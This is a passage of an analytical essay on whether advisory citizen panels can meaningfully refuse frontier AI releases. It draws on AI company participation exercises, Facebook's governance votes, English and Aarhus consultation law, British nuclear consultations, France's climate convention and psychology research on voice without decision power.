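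A higher level doesn't guarantee a power to refuse, either. At L3 the company must obey any decision within the panel's *remit*, the question it was set up to answer. If the remit were to choose between three release dates, the choice would be binding, but the panel couldn't choose "never". Frazier's council, which picks three model constitutions from a pool, has a similar gap. A company could also avoid L3 control by not convening a panel for the model it most wants to release. L4 prevents this because the company's plan to deploy a model would itself start the process.

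Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for every decision. They warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. They would also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to commit itself legally and technically, and public trust. They think the case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, which are close to what many advocates want a panel on frontier AI to decide.

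### What AI companies have asked the public

When researchers first looked closely at public participation inside AI companies, they found little of it. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees mostly liked the idea of participation but could describe few cases of it. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, usually experts, for feedback on a product. None of the work gave participants any power to decide. One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

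Three interviewees saw a need for public participation on general-purpose systems, whose uses and effects on the public are less clear. Two others worried that these systems were developing quickly and might be hard for non-technical people to follow. One interviewee recalled that a session on the benefits and harms of AI models in general lacked focus and produced nothing the company found useful. A panel on frontier AI would face the same vagueness. Another interviewee said that five years of bad headlines about technology companies had not affected share prices or revenue. This is one person's impression, but it counts against plans that rely on reputational damage to enforce a panel's refusal.

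The ladder is also easy to misuse. Groves and colleagues sort methods onto it and place citizens' juries among the degrees of citizen power, but by Arnstein's criteria a jury whose verdict the company may ignore is tokenism. A citizens' jury is a way of organising a discussion, and the format doesn't determine what the convenor has to do with the verdict. They also put surveys under non-participation, whereas Arnstein treated them as consultation.

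Two of the interviewees brought up "participation washing", the phrase Frazier later used. Groves and colleagues credit it to Mona Sloane and her co-authors, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They complain that developers may advertise a commitment to marginalised communities while using their members as labour, often without recognising the work. Abeba Birhane and colleagues classify participation by its purpose, which may be to improve an algorithm's performance, to improve how developers build it, or to let people explore together what they want from it. One of their cases concerns language technology for te reo Māori, and they acknowledge that people who help to build such a product may later be harmed by it. Participation washing therefore differs somewhat from tokenism, since a token participant might contribute nothing, while these participants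 give the developer useful work and a better reputation but receive no power in return.

Most leading AI organisations had begun to try out democratic processes by 2025, according to Ovadya and colleagues. Anthropic's is the best documented. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited a sample of American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 people wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, after such people had written confused or off-topic statements in a pilot.

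Moderators then reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and ideas they judged irrelevant or technically infeasible. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The organisers scored each remaining statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

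Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group. Suppose one group makes up two-thirds of the participants and 95% of its members support a statement, while the other third is evenly split. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, and the statement fails. This is a reasonable way to avoid training a model on one faction's values. Like the rule at Taiwan's online tables, it also removes popular demands that a sizeable minority dislikes.

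The format ruled out some refusals. Anthropic trains a model on a constitution by having another model compare two possible responses, so every principle has to take a form such as "choose the response that is less racist". Nobody can use a principle in that form to call for an end to building the model, so the participants could shape the chatbot's behaviour but had no say in whether it should exist.

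The public constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI*. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Both were research models, but Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a deployed model. They say the exercise arguably reached L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the result.

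Anthropic was largely open about this. It published the data and a long list of its own doubtful judgement calls, and it presented the work as an experiment. It did not promise to adopt the result, and its later practice shows how little such an experiment commits a company to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic now wants its main models to have. Its named authors are Anthropic staff and "several Claude models", and its acknowledgements include colleagues and outside reviewers. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave. It says it sought feedback from experts and from earlier versions of Claude, but it mentions no public process.

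OpenAI has asked the public for input in two main ways. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods of asking people how AI systems should behave. In 2025 its collective alignment work had about 1,000 people judge model responses and compared their views with the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to act. The company decided which disagreements would change the text, so this is also L1 under the Democracy Levels. The 2025 work was more directly connected to products than the grants were, because OpenAI used the answers to review a document already in force.

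At Meta, the body with binding power is not the one meant to represent the public. The company's Community Forums aim to represent the population, and one in 2023 brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss generative AI. Ovadya and colleagues put the forums at L1 because they only inform the company's policies and products. Meta's Oversight Board, a small group of experts and public figures that wasn't designed to represent the public, reviews decisions about what users may post. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at L4, but its advice on general policy is not binding and is at L1.

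The board shows that a technology company can commit to obeying outsiders on a narrow question. But Meta loses very little from a wrong ruling about one post, while a refusal to release a frontier model could cost a company billions. None of these exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave a representative public the power to stop a release.

### The Facebook votes

Facebook once went further than any of them by promising its users binding votes on its policies. In April 2009 it asked them to choose between its old policy documents and a new set. The result would bind the company if 30% of its roughly 200 million users took part. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that turnout was 0.32% when voting closed, and that about three-quarters of the voters had chosen the new documents. Facebook then said it would ignore the threshold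 and treat the result as valid.

Some observers had doubted the offer from the start. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called the vote "democracy theatre" and thought it was meant to ward off criticism. A second vote, in June 2012, drew only about 340,000 people.

In December 2012 Facebook users voted on several changes that the company had proposed, one of which would abolish such votes. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) gives the final count as 589,141 against the changes and 79,731 in favour, so about 88% of voters said no. But less than 0.07% of users had voted, and the result was only advisory unless about 300 million did, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. The company could hardly blame a lack of publicity this time, since it had emailed more than a billion users, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More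 Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Facebook went ahead with the changes, and ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reported the end of the voting system.

About 640,000 people voted in April 2009 and about 669,000 in December 2012, but the number needed to bind the company had risen fivefold because it was a percentage of a fast-growing membership. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that both the 30% rule and the one-week voting period were hard to satisfy. Facebook waived the rule in 2009, when voters sided with the company, and applied it in 2012, when they didn't. Two votes are too few to prove that this was a policy, and nobody knows what the company would have done in 2009 if users had preferred the old documents.

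Facebook had a fair point about turnout. People who vote on a website's terms of service are unlikely to be typical of its users, and it would be odd to let 589,141 of them decide for a billion. A quorum is a normal protection against that. But the company chose to let its own proposal pass if too few people voted. It could instead have left the old rules in place until a proposal won enough support, or put the question to a random sample of a few thousand users, which would have been far more representative than 669,000 volunteers.

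The Facebook votes formally gave users a binding power, which the Democracy Levels would class as L3. But users could not meet the condition for using it, so in practice Facebook was only consulting them. They also lacked the power to decide whether the system would continue, which separates L5 from the levels below it. Facebook abolished the system even though users had voted by more than seven to one to keep it.

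## Consultations held after the decision was made

Facebook at least told its users in advance what turnout would make their vote binding. Many convenors consult the public without any rule about what would change their minds, and some consult even though no response would change them. A *predetermined decision* is one the convenor has already settled in substance when it consults the public.

Preferring one outcome doesn't make a decision predetermined. A minister may favour a new power station and still be ready to drop it if it would cost more than expected. The decision is predetermined only if no answer the public might plausibly give would have changed it. Outsiders can't observe this directly, because they see only how the convenor responds to the answers it gets. Courts and researchers therefore look for signs such as a contract the convenor signed before the consultation opened,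 or an obvious option missing from the questionnaire.

### How English courts judge a consultation

In 1985 an English judge quashed a decision by the London borough of Brent to close two schools, because the council had consulted parents unlawfully. He accepted four requirements that a barrister, Stephen Sedley, had put to him. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after the name of the case:

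- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
- It must allow adequate time for this.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes the final decision.

The requirement to consult at a formative stage is the one aimed most directly at predetermined decisions. It is also the one claimants most often accuse authorities of breaking, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Backing just one horse in a consultation process can be unfair* (2014).

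The UK Supreme Court endorsed all four principles in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). The case concerned a benefit that relieved poor households of some or all of their council tax, the local tax on homes. Central government had paid for the benefit until April 2013. It then cut the funding by about 10% and told councils to design their own schemes. Haringey decided to pass the whole shortfall on to claimants of working age, who would lose about a fifth of their support.

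The council delivered a booklet and a questionnaire to 36,000 households. It asked whether to spread the cut equally or protect some groups at the expense of others. It didn't mention that it could raise council tax, cut services or draw on its £76.8 million of reserves. Paul Nicolson, a clergyman who campaigned against poverty, wrote to oppose the whole cut. The council answered that it was unclear which group he wanted to protect. He replied that other councils were absorbing the loss and that Haringey was not consulting anyone "about that central issue".

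The court agreed with him. About 58% of English councils had absorbed some or all of the shortfall, so the alternatives were realistic, but Haringey had presented the cut to claimants as a fact. The judges contrasted this with Birmingham, which had proposed a similar cut but told residents it could avoid the cut by raising council tax by around 4.4%, reducing services, or both. Haringey could have complied by briefly mentioning these options and explaining why it rejected them.

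The Gunning principles are much less useful against a convenor that has already decided but writes a balanced document. English law lets an authority consult on a preferred option as long as people can see the other options. Haringey could have described every alternative fairly and then made the same cut. The duty to consider responses conscientiously should prevent this, but a court can usually judge an authority's state of mind only from what its officials did and wrote. Haringey's officials had analysed the responses at length, and the council exempted disabled people as a result. A consultation can therefore change a detail without changing the main decision.

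Lord Reed, one of the judges, stressed that English common law imposes no general duty to consult people before adopting a measure that affects them. A duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice, and a statute can require consultation after the authority has decided on its proposal. These duties generally apply to public bodies, so they would not bind a private company that convened a panel voluntarily.

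The claimants gained little from winning. The court declared the consultation unlawful but refused to order a new one, because the scheme would have been running for two years by the next financial year.

### The requirement that all options be open

Environmental decisions in most of Europe also fall under the 1998 Aarhus Convention. Article 6(4) requires governments to arrange public participation early, "when all options are open". This looks stricter than the formative-stage requirement, because a proposal can still be taking shape after its sponsors have ruled out abandoning it.

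The article is most useful where a government commits itself before the official procedure begins. In 2006 the Dutch government agreed with the owners of the Borssele nuclear power plant that it could run until 2033. ClientEarth's *New findings* (2019) reports that the committee overseeing the Convention found the Netherlands in breach, because it had in effect extended the plant's life without letting the public participate early, while all options were open. A later consultation on the technical terms of the licence could not make up for the lack of early participation.

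But large projects involve many decisions, and nobody can keep every option open until the last one. According to ClientEarth, the committee held in a complaint about HS2, a planned British high-speed railway, that the Convention doesn't prescribe which options a government must consider at each stage. A government can therefore settle whether to build something and later ask only where it should go. That is reasonable if the public had a chance to object at the earlier stage. Otherwise each consultation may look fair even though none of them covered the most important question.

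Frontier AI development also happens in stages. A company raises money, builds data centres and trains a model before it considers a release. If it waits until just before the release to convene a panel, it will already have spent most of the money, and the panel will come under pressure to find the risk acceptable. On the Aarhus principle, public consultation should take place before training begins.

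The Convention binds states rather than companies, and the committee cannot cancel a permit. States also keep breaking the rule in the most obvious way, by inviting the public to participate after construction has started or finished. A digest of the committee's cases by the European Environmental Bureau (EEB, 2026) has a separate heading for this violation.

Both legal tests protect people's chance to influence a decision, but neither lets them refuse it. An authority can consult early, describe every option, read every response and then lawfully do what it first proposed. An authority that complies with the tests in good faith satisfies premise 2 of the argument if the premise requires only that a refusal could have had some effect, but not if it requires a veto.

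### Nuclear power in Britain

Even a long and thorough hearing can exclude the main decision. In 1977 the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale, on the coast of Cumbria, to reprocess used fuel from British and foreign reactors. Mr Justice Parker, a High Court judge, spent 100 days hearing evidence on whether to allow it. The government had already agreed to let the company seek foreign contracts. Parker recommended approval, Parliament agreed in 1978, and the plant opened in 1994.

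Brian Wynne, a sociologist who had taken part on the objectors' side, argued in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) that the judge, Parker, treated the dispute as one about facts, which he could settle by weighing evidence as he would in court. Many objectors were also asking whether the public could trust the nuclear industry, and whether the country should commit itself to a future that depended on plutonium. The inquiry had no good way to handle these questions other than to treat them as mistakes about radiation or energy demand. Wynne saw the inquiry as a ritual that showed the public that a rational authority was in charge. His criticism applies even if Parker was honest and willing to listen.

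Wynne's reading can be taken too far. Some of the dispute was about facts, and Parker's ruling against the objectors after 100 days of evidence doesn't show that he would have ruled that way whatever they said. But Wynne's point would hold even if Parker had a completely open mind, because it is about which objections could count. The Gunning principles would not have helped the objectors much, since they had plenty of time and information.

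Nearly three decades later, the government consulted much less thoroughly on whether to support new nuclear stations. In 2003 it had promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing its policy of not supporting them. It announced a review in November 2005, consulted for 12 weeks, and came out in favour of new stations in July 2006. Greenpeace, which had made a submission, challenged the decision in court.

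Mr Justice Sullivan ruled in February 2007 that something had gone "clearly and radically wrong". Thornton and Edwards' *Power hungry* explains that the consultation document read like a list of issues, with no proposals and nothing of substance on the two critical questions of cost and nuclear waste. What it did contain about waste was misleading. According to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), the government's advisory committee on waste published its draft report two weeks after the consultation closed, and nobody got a chance to comment on it.

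Greenpeace asked the judge, Sullivan, to quash the government's decision, but he only declared the process unlawful, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. He also said it would be hard to challenge the substance of such a decision unless the government had acted in bad faith or absurdly. Greenpeace's *Government nuclear consultation reaches submission deadline* (2007) quotes the prime minister, Tony Blair, as responding that the ruling "won't affect the policy at all". Blair added that he couldn't see how Britain would meet its climate targets without replacing its nuclear stations. Perhaps he meant only that a better consultation would reach the same conclusion, but it was odd to say this before holding one.

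The government consulted again from May 2007. It corrected the earlier lack of a proposal by stating a "preliminary view" that energy companies should have the option of building new stations, and by publishing its reasons. On 8 September it held a day of discussion for members of the public in nine cities. World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* reported that 949 people gave their views and 44% were in favour. The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007) gave a slightly higher figure and added that 92% were worried about new nuclear waste.

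A complaint by Greenpeace later revealed how the organisers had prepared the participants' briefing. Opinion Leader, the research company that ran the events, had tested the materials on 30 members of the public and shown drafts to a group that included environmentalists, unions and the nuclear industry. But the Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the market researchers' code of conduct, found that the government department sponsoring the consultation had reviewed the last round of comments and prepared the final text. Opinion Leader approved the changes without seeing all the comments and kept no record of who had changed what.

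The board concluded that some information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, and created a material risk of leading people towards a particular answer. It considered independent checks especially important because the client had already expressed a view. Green reports in *Nuclear power consultation 'flawed'* that the board dismissed four other grounds of complaint, and that Opinion Leader rejected the one finding against it. The ruling shows how a convenor can influence a panel by making the last round of edits to the briefing, without lying to the panel or choosing its members, though it doesn't show that a better briefing would have changed anyone's mind.

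In January 2008 the government confirmed its preliminary view. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008) reports 2,700 written responses and 1,600 people at meetings. It acknowledges that many supporters of nuclear power had attached conditions, some of which the government promised to meet. Operators would have to put aside money to dismantle their stations and pay their full share of waste costs, and the nuclear inspectorate would get more resources. If the consultation prompted these measures, it did some good, though as in Haringey, it affected the terms of the decision more than the decision itself.

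The government later said that the breach of the research code "does not undermine our decision", according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. This could well be true, since the government also had written responses and its own analysis. If so, the citizens' views can't have mattered much, and the government could hardly use them as evidence that the public had agreed. Daily Research News Online quotes a warning from the government's law firm that further legal challenges could delay the programme by a year or more if the government kept giving the impression that the outcome was "a foregone conclusion". A government can reduce that risk either by being willing to change its decision or by being more careful about the impression it gives.

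### Taking part or boycotting

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and the Green Alliance walked out of the government's nuclear consultation the week before its public events in September 2007. Electrical Review's *Green groups pull out of Brown’s nuclear consultation* reports that they thought the government had already decided, that its information was neither fair nor balanced, and that it had not fully considered the alternatives.

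Critics who take part in a predetermined consultation risk giving it credibility, because the convenor can later say that it heard every side. The British groups made that claim harder to make by leaving. openDemocracy judged that the government's hope of reaching a consensus began to unravel when they left. A boycott attacks premise 4 of the argument. The groups that boycott may not affect the decision, but they tell the public not to treat the result as its own.

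Some of the harm fell on the people at the events. Meg, a sales assistant from Cardiff who attended one, wrote on Greenpeace's website that she was glad she had read the site beforehand and sorry that the organisation had withdrawn. An expert from Friends of the Earth complained that the presentations left out good options for renewable energy and that "we were never able to put our side of the case across". The ruling on the briefing materials partly supports that complaint, but his organisation had also given up its chance to make the case inside the consultation. With support at only 44% or 46%, a good speaker on the other side might have visibly changed the result.

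Whether to boycott a consultation should depend on what staying away could achieve. If the convenor has ruled out the answer a group wants, the group gains little by helping to choose among the others and may do more good by publicly explaining its absence. If the panel can say no and the convenor has promised to publish the result, a boycott mostly leaves the members worse informed. A boycott also works only if people notice it. Four well-known environmental organisations could make the news, but a small local group probably couldn't.

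A group can often avoid a final choice by setting conditions. It could offer to brief a panel if it sees the final materials, if "none of these" is among the answers, and if the convenor publishes any dissent in full. If the convenor refuses, the group has a good public reason to leave. The Philadelphia residents in Arnstein's account did something similar when they withheld their endorsement until the city gave them a share of power. Leaving doesn't have to end a group's involvement. Greenpeace made its successful complaint about the briefing after it had walked out.

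Panel members are in a weaker position because if one declines an invitation, the organisers replace her with someone of similar age and background, and nobody hears about it. Her best option is usually to attend, ask why an answer is missing, and persuade others to put the objection in the report.

### Choosing among the proposals afterwards

A convenor that hasn't decided anything in advance can still keep control by choosing which recommendations to follow. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, made up of 150 people chosen by lot, met between October 2019 and June 2020. The government had set the target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, and it asked the members how to reach it in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into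 regulations.

The members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three of them, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways, and said he would take up the other 146. Ministers and parliament then weakened several of those. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken account of their proposals.

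The French government had not decided everything beforehand, and some of the proposals became law. Macron couldn't promise how parliament would vote, but he could have sent it the members' own texts and let it reject them openly. His promise did more harm than a modest one would have, because it gave the members reason to think the government would not select among their proposals before parliament or the voters saw them.

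Accepting 146 of 149 proposals (98%) sounds generous next to a mark of 3.3. But the number of accepted proposals is a poor measure of a panel's power if the convenor rejects or dilutes the ones that would require the most spending or policy change. Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), a study of 571 proposals from participatory processes held by Spanish municipalities. The authorities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if it had support within the municipality.

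In the study, Spanish authorities were least likely to act on local proposals that were expensive or contrary to existing policy. This is partly reasonable, because an expensive proposal needs a stronger case, and the study can't fully separate proposals that the authorities found inconvenient from proposals that were bad. Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, did better than other methods, perhaps because the authorities had set the money aside in advance. Local proposals in Spain are very different from frontier AI, but a panel's refusal to let a company release its best model would also be very expensive and contrary to the company's existing policy.

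### Refusals that drop out of the record

Officials may also write up a consultation in a way that makes it hard to see later that anyone refused. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, looked for this in 22 documents about three American public bodies' use of AI and surveillance. They compared contracts, evaluations, ordinances and other records with what residents and campaigners had said. They argue that officials recorded mostly the kinds of input that didn't restrict their own choices, which the paper calls the "legibility trap". An agency decides before any meeting what it will record, such as attendance or comments on particular features, and a demand not to use the system at all fits none of those categories.

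Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a statistical tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. The outside participants it listed included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows the families taking part or records the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child, even as one the county considered and rejected.

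Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or city council approval. Campaigners opposed it at several council hearings. At one in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told councillors that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor who voted to extend the contract explained that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty had challenged the whole basis of the surveillance, and that the council treated her objection as one preference to weigh against another. A later ordinance required a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but made an exception for emergencies and let the police define them.

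In Oakland, California, participation had more effect. The city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this partial success. The law established a power to refuse before any particular proposal came up, the commission was independent of the police, those who wanted the technology had to justify it, and they had to report on it every year. Residents had won these rules by organising against an earlier surveillance project at the city's port.

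In Oakland, the elected council has the power to refuse, and the commission of nine volunteers only advises it. An advisory panel can apparently benefit a good deal when it must be consulted before someone else with the power to refuse makes a decision. Even so, the commission had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

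Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for their differences, so the cases can't show how common the pattern is. Documents show what officials wrote down, but not what they considered in private or whether they had made up their minds. The researchers settled disagreements about how to classify passages through discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed at first. Because Oakland is a single case, it is hard to tell which of the four conditions mattered.

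Some of the evidence is weaker than the general claim requires. None of the eight documents on Allegheny comes from a community group, and the evidence that families objected to the treatment of poverty comes from a separate study. In Detroit, the record includes opposition to renewing the contract, which is quite close to a demand to stop using the technology. Petty's testimony and the councillor's reply come from a radio station's report of the meeting. An elected council may hear an objection and vote against it, even wrongly, without having made the decision in advance.

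Pandey and Saxena say their argument would be refuted by a single case of a well-designed participatory process that held a public AI system to account without any legal authority outside the institution. They found no such case, though there is one of this general kind outside AI.

### A refusal that helped stop a project

In May 2016 a royal commission advised the government of South Australia to pursue a plan to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. The commission expected the project to bring the state more than A$100 billion in profit over its life. The premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested, and his government convened a citizens' jury of more than 300 people, which met for six days in October and November. The government asked the jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

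Two-thirds of the jury said that it should not do so under any circumstances. Their report cited doubts about the economic forecasts, distrust of the government's ability to manage the project, and the lack of consent from Aboriginal people, whose land might host the site.

The jury had no veto, and Weatherill didn't treat its answer as final. A week later he proposed a statewide referendum, with a right of refusal for any Aboriginal community whose land was affected. But the opposition Liberal Party had publicly opposed the plan within days of the verdict. Weatherill had said he would hold a referendum only if both main parties supported it, so there wasn't one, and in 2017 he declared the plan dead.

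It is hard to say how much the jury contributed. Aboriginal groups and environmentalists were already campaigning against the dump, some economists doubted the forecasts, and the Liberals had an interest in embarrassing the government before an election, so they might have turned against the plan anyway. However, the timing suggests that the jury at least gave them a good opportunity to do so, because opposing the dump now meant agreeing with several hundred ordinary people who had studied it.

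The words "if any" in the question allowed the jury to reject the whole plan, which Haringey had not invited anyone to do in its questionnaire. If the government had asked only where to put the waste or how to spend the profits, the same jurors might have produced a report that looked like approval.

The jury's answer was also more convincing because the convenor had seemed to want the opposite one. In the earlier invented example of a slanted briefing, a yes raised the probability that informed citizens would accept the risk from 50% to only 57%. But the same panel says no with probability 0.2 if informed citizens would accept the risk and 0.4 if they would refuse it, so a no raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 67%.

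Above all, the plan needed cooperation that its opponents could withhold. A state law passed in 2000 banned the import and storage of nuclear waste, so the plan couldn't go ahead unless parliament changed the law. The project would also have lasted for decades and through many changes of government, and foreign customers were unlikely to sign contracts that the next premier might cancel. The plan therefore needed the support of both main parties, and the jury, though it couldn't stop the plan by itself, helped turn one of them against it.

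This doesn't fit Pandey and Saxena's counter-case exactly, partly because it concerned waste and partly because the law already blocked the project, though the jury had no legal authority of its own. A company that wants to train a frontier model usually has the money, computers and staff already, and in most countries it doesn't need parliament to change a law first. If a panel advised it to stop, the company could carry on, and its opponents would need a majority in parliament to stop it.

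## Experiments on having a say without having power

Premise 4 predicts that companies, governments and much of the public would treat a panel's approval as authorization even though the panel could not have stopped anything. The panel's lack of power would be obvious to everyone if it refused and its convenor carried on. Psychologists have tested how people react to having a say without power since the 1970s, mostly with students and employees. More recently, political scientists have tested how citizens react to public decisions made by other people.

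Psychologists call a chance to state one's views *voice*. The members of an advisory panel have voice without power, while other citizens have neither and only hear about the panel afterwards. Experiments on voice therefore show fairly directly how panel members might feel, but premise 4 is mostly about the other citizens, who may react differently.

### A say that changes nothing

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s, distinguished *decision control*, which is power over the verdict, from *process control*, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) reviews experiments in which people liked adversarial hearings best. In these hearings, each side chooses someone to present its case and a third party gives a binding decision. People in several countries were content to give up decision control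 as long as they kept process control.

That is encouraging for advisory panels, which have a good deal of process control and no decision control. But the third party who decides a court case has nothing to gain from the verdict, while a company deciding whether to follow its own panel's advice has a stake in the decision.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value having a say only because they hope to influence the result. They had 179 undergraduates work on a task towards a goal that the experimenter set. One group could comment before the experimenter settled the goal, another only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and a third not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

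This is the best experimental support for premise 4. Nobody had to mislead the students in the second group about their influence, because the goal was already fixed when they spoke. Hope of changing the result can explain why speaking before the goal was set did better than speaking afterwards, but it can't easily explain why speaking afterwards did better than not speaking at all.

One explanation is that people take being asked as a sign of respect. *SELF APPRAISAL ‘VOICE’ AND PERCEPTIONS OF JUSTICE* (2003) reports two studies in which people appraised their own written assignments and researchers randomly promised them different amounts of influence over the final evaluation. Participants who felt that the evaluator appreciated their comments saw the process as fairer. The researchers didn't randomise appreciation, though, so people who already thought the process was fair may have felt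 more appreciated as a result.

Elected officials might get a similar benefit from listening after a decision. In a Swedish study, *Det är inte över förrän det är över*, de Fine Licht et al. (2023) used fictional written accounts of how officials dealt with citizens after a controversial decision. They conclude that such contact may be an underused way for politicians to reconnect with people who are upset, but warn that the results may differ for real decisions, which can matter a great deal to individuals and their communities.

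People who have a say still care whether it can influence the result. In Menke's experiment, 104 undergraduates reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They rated the procedure as fairer when their comments seemed likely to influence the result, and when the person in charge treated them more considerately. This is consistent with the 1990 experiment on goals. Menke compared a say that had influence with one that had little, while Lind and his colleagues also included people who had no say. Together the two experiments suggest that people think a procedure is fairest when they have a say with influence, less fair when they have a say without influence, and least fair when they have no say.

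Menke found no difference between the groups in the kind of comments they wrote. If the same is true of citizen panels, members of a powerless panel would contribute much the same arguments as members with a veto, and their approval would be equally good evidence. It may not be, because commenting on a simulated appraisal takes a few minutes, while a panel member has to give up several weekends.

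### When being asked makes things worse

Having a say can also make people angrier about a bad result. In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger studied people who received an unfairly small share of the pay for a task. He varied whether they could tell the person dividing the money what they thought was fair, and whether their share stayed low or improved over time. The effect of having a say depended on whether their share improved.

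Two years later Folger and three colleagues named two opposite effects. In the *fair process effect*, people are more satisfied with the same result when they think the procedure was fair. In the *frustration effect*, people who had a say end up more dissatisfied than people who had none. The frustration effect appeared when underpaid participants learned that a peer also thought their pay unfair. Participants with nobody to confirm their suspicion were more inclined to give the procedure the benefit of the doubt.

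With a lay panel, critics could play the part of the peer. If environmental groups, journalists and former employees all said that a company had been unfair to ignore its panel, the members would probably be angrier than if the company had never invited them. The 2007 boycott of the British nuclear consultation may have worked partly this way, by showing participants and onlookers that other people distrusted the consultation too.

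Raised expectations probably add to the frustration. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that people who have a say in a process come to expect that they will get what they want. A company may increase the members' disappointment by asking for their advice, even if it never promises to follow it. If a convenor does promise this, as President Macron did to the French climate convention, expectations will be higher still.

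Stacy Ulbig reached a similar conclusion about ordinary citizens in *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008). Her survey separated people's sense that they could speak to government from their sense that speaking had any influence. People who felt more able to speak were not more trusting of government or more satisfied with its policies unless they also believed that they had influence. This seems to conflict with the experiment on work goals, but a student who comments once on a goal in a laboratory has no history with the experimenter, while a resident who has been to five council meetings may have learned whether speaking there has any effect.

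Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) examined *pseudo voice*, their name for asking employees' opinions with no intention of considering them. A textile factory operator had described it to other researchers: "it's already been agreed upon before they even ask your opinion". De Vries and her colleagues surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation, 42% of those invited. The employees rated on seven-point scales how much chance they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict their team had.

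Employees with more opportunity to speak up did so more, but this link was weaker the more they thought their input was disregarded (an interaction of −0.21, *p* = 0.015). Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict with colleagues. The organisation may therefore have lost useful information and goodwill wherever staff thought nobody would use what they said.

The survey shows that the benefits of an opportunity to speak shrink when people think their manager disregards them, but it doesn't show that being ignored is worse than never being asked. Because the survey was taken at one time, it also can't establish that disregard caused the silence. Employees who rarely speak may conclude that nobody listens. Few of these employees felt ignored, with an average disregard rating of 2.08 out of 7, so the study provides little evidence about workplaces where everybody knows that the consultation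 is a sham.

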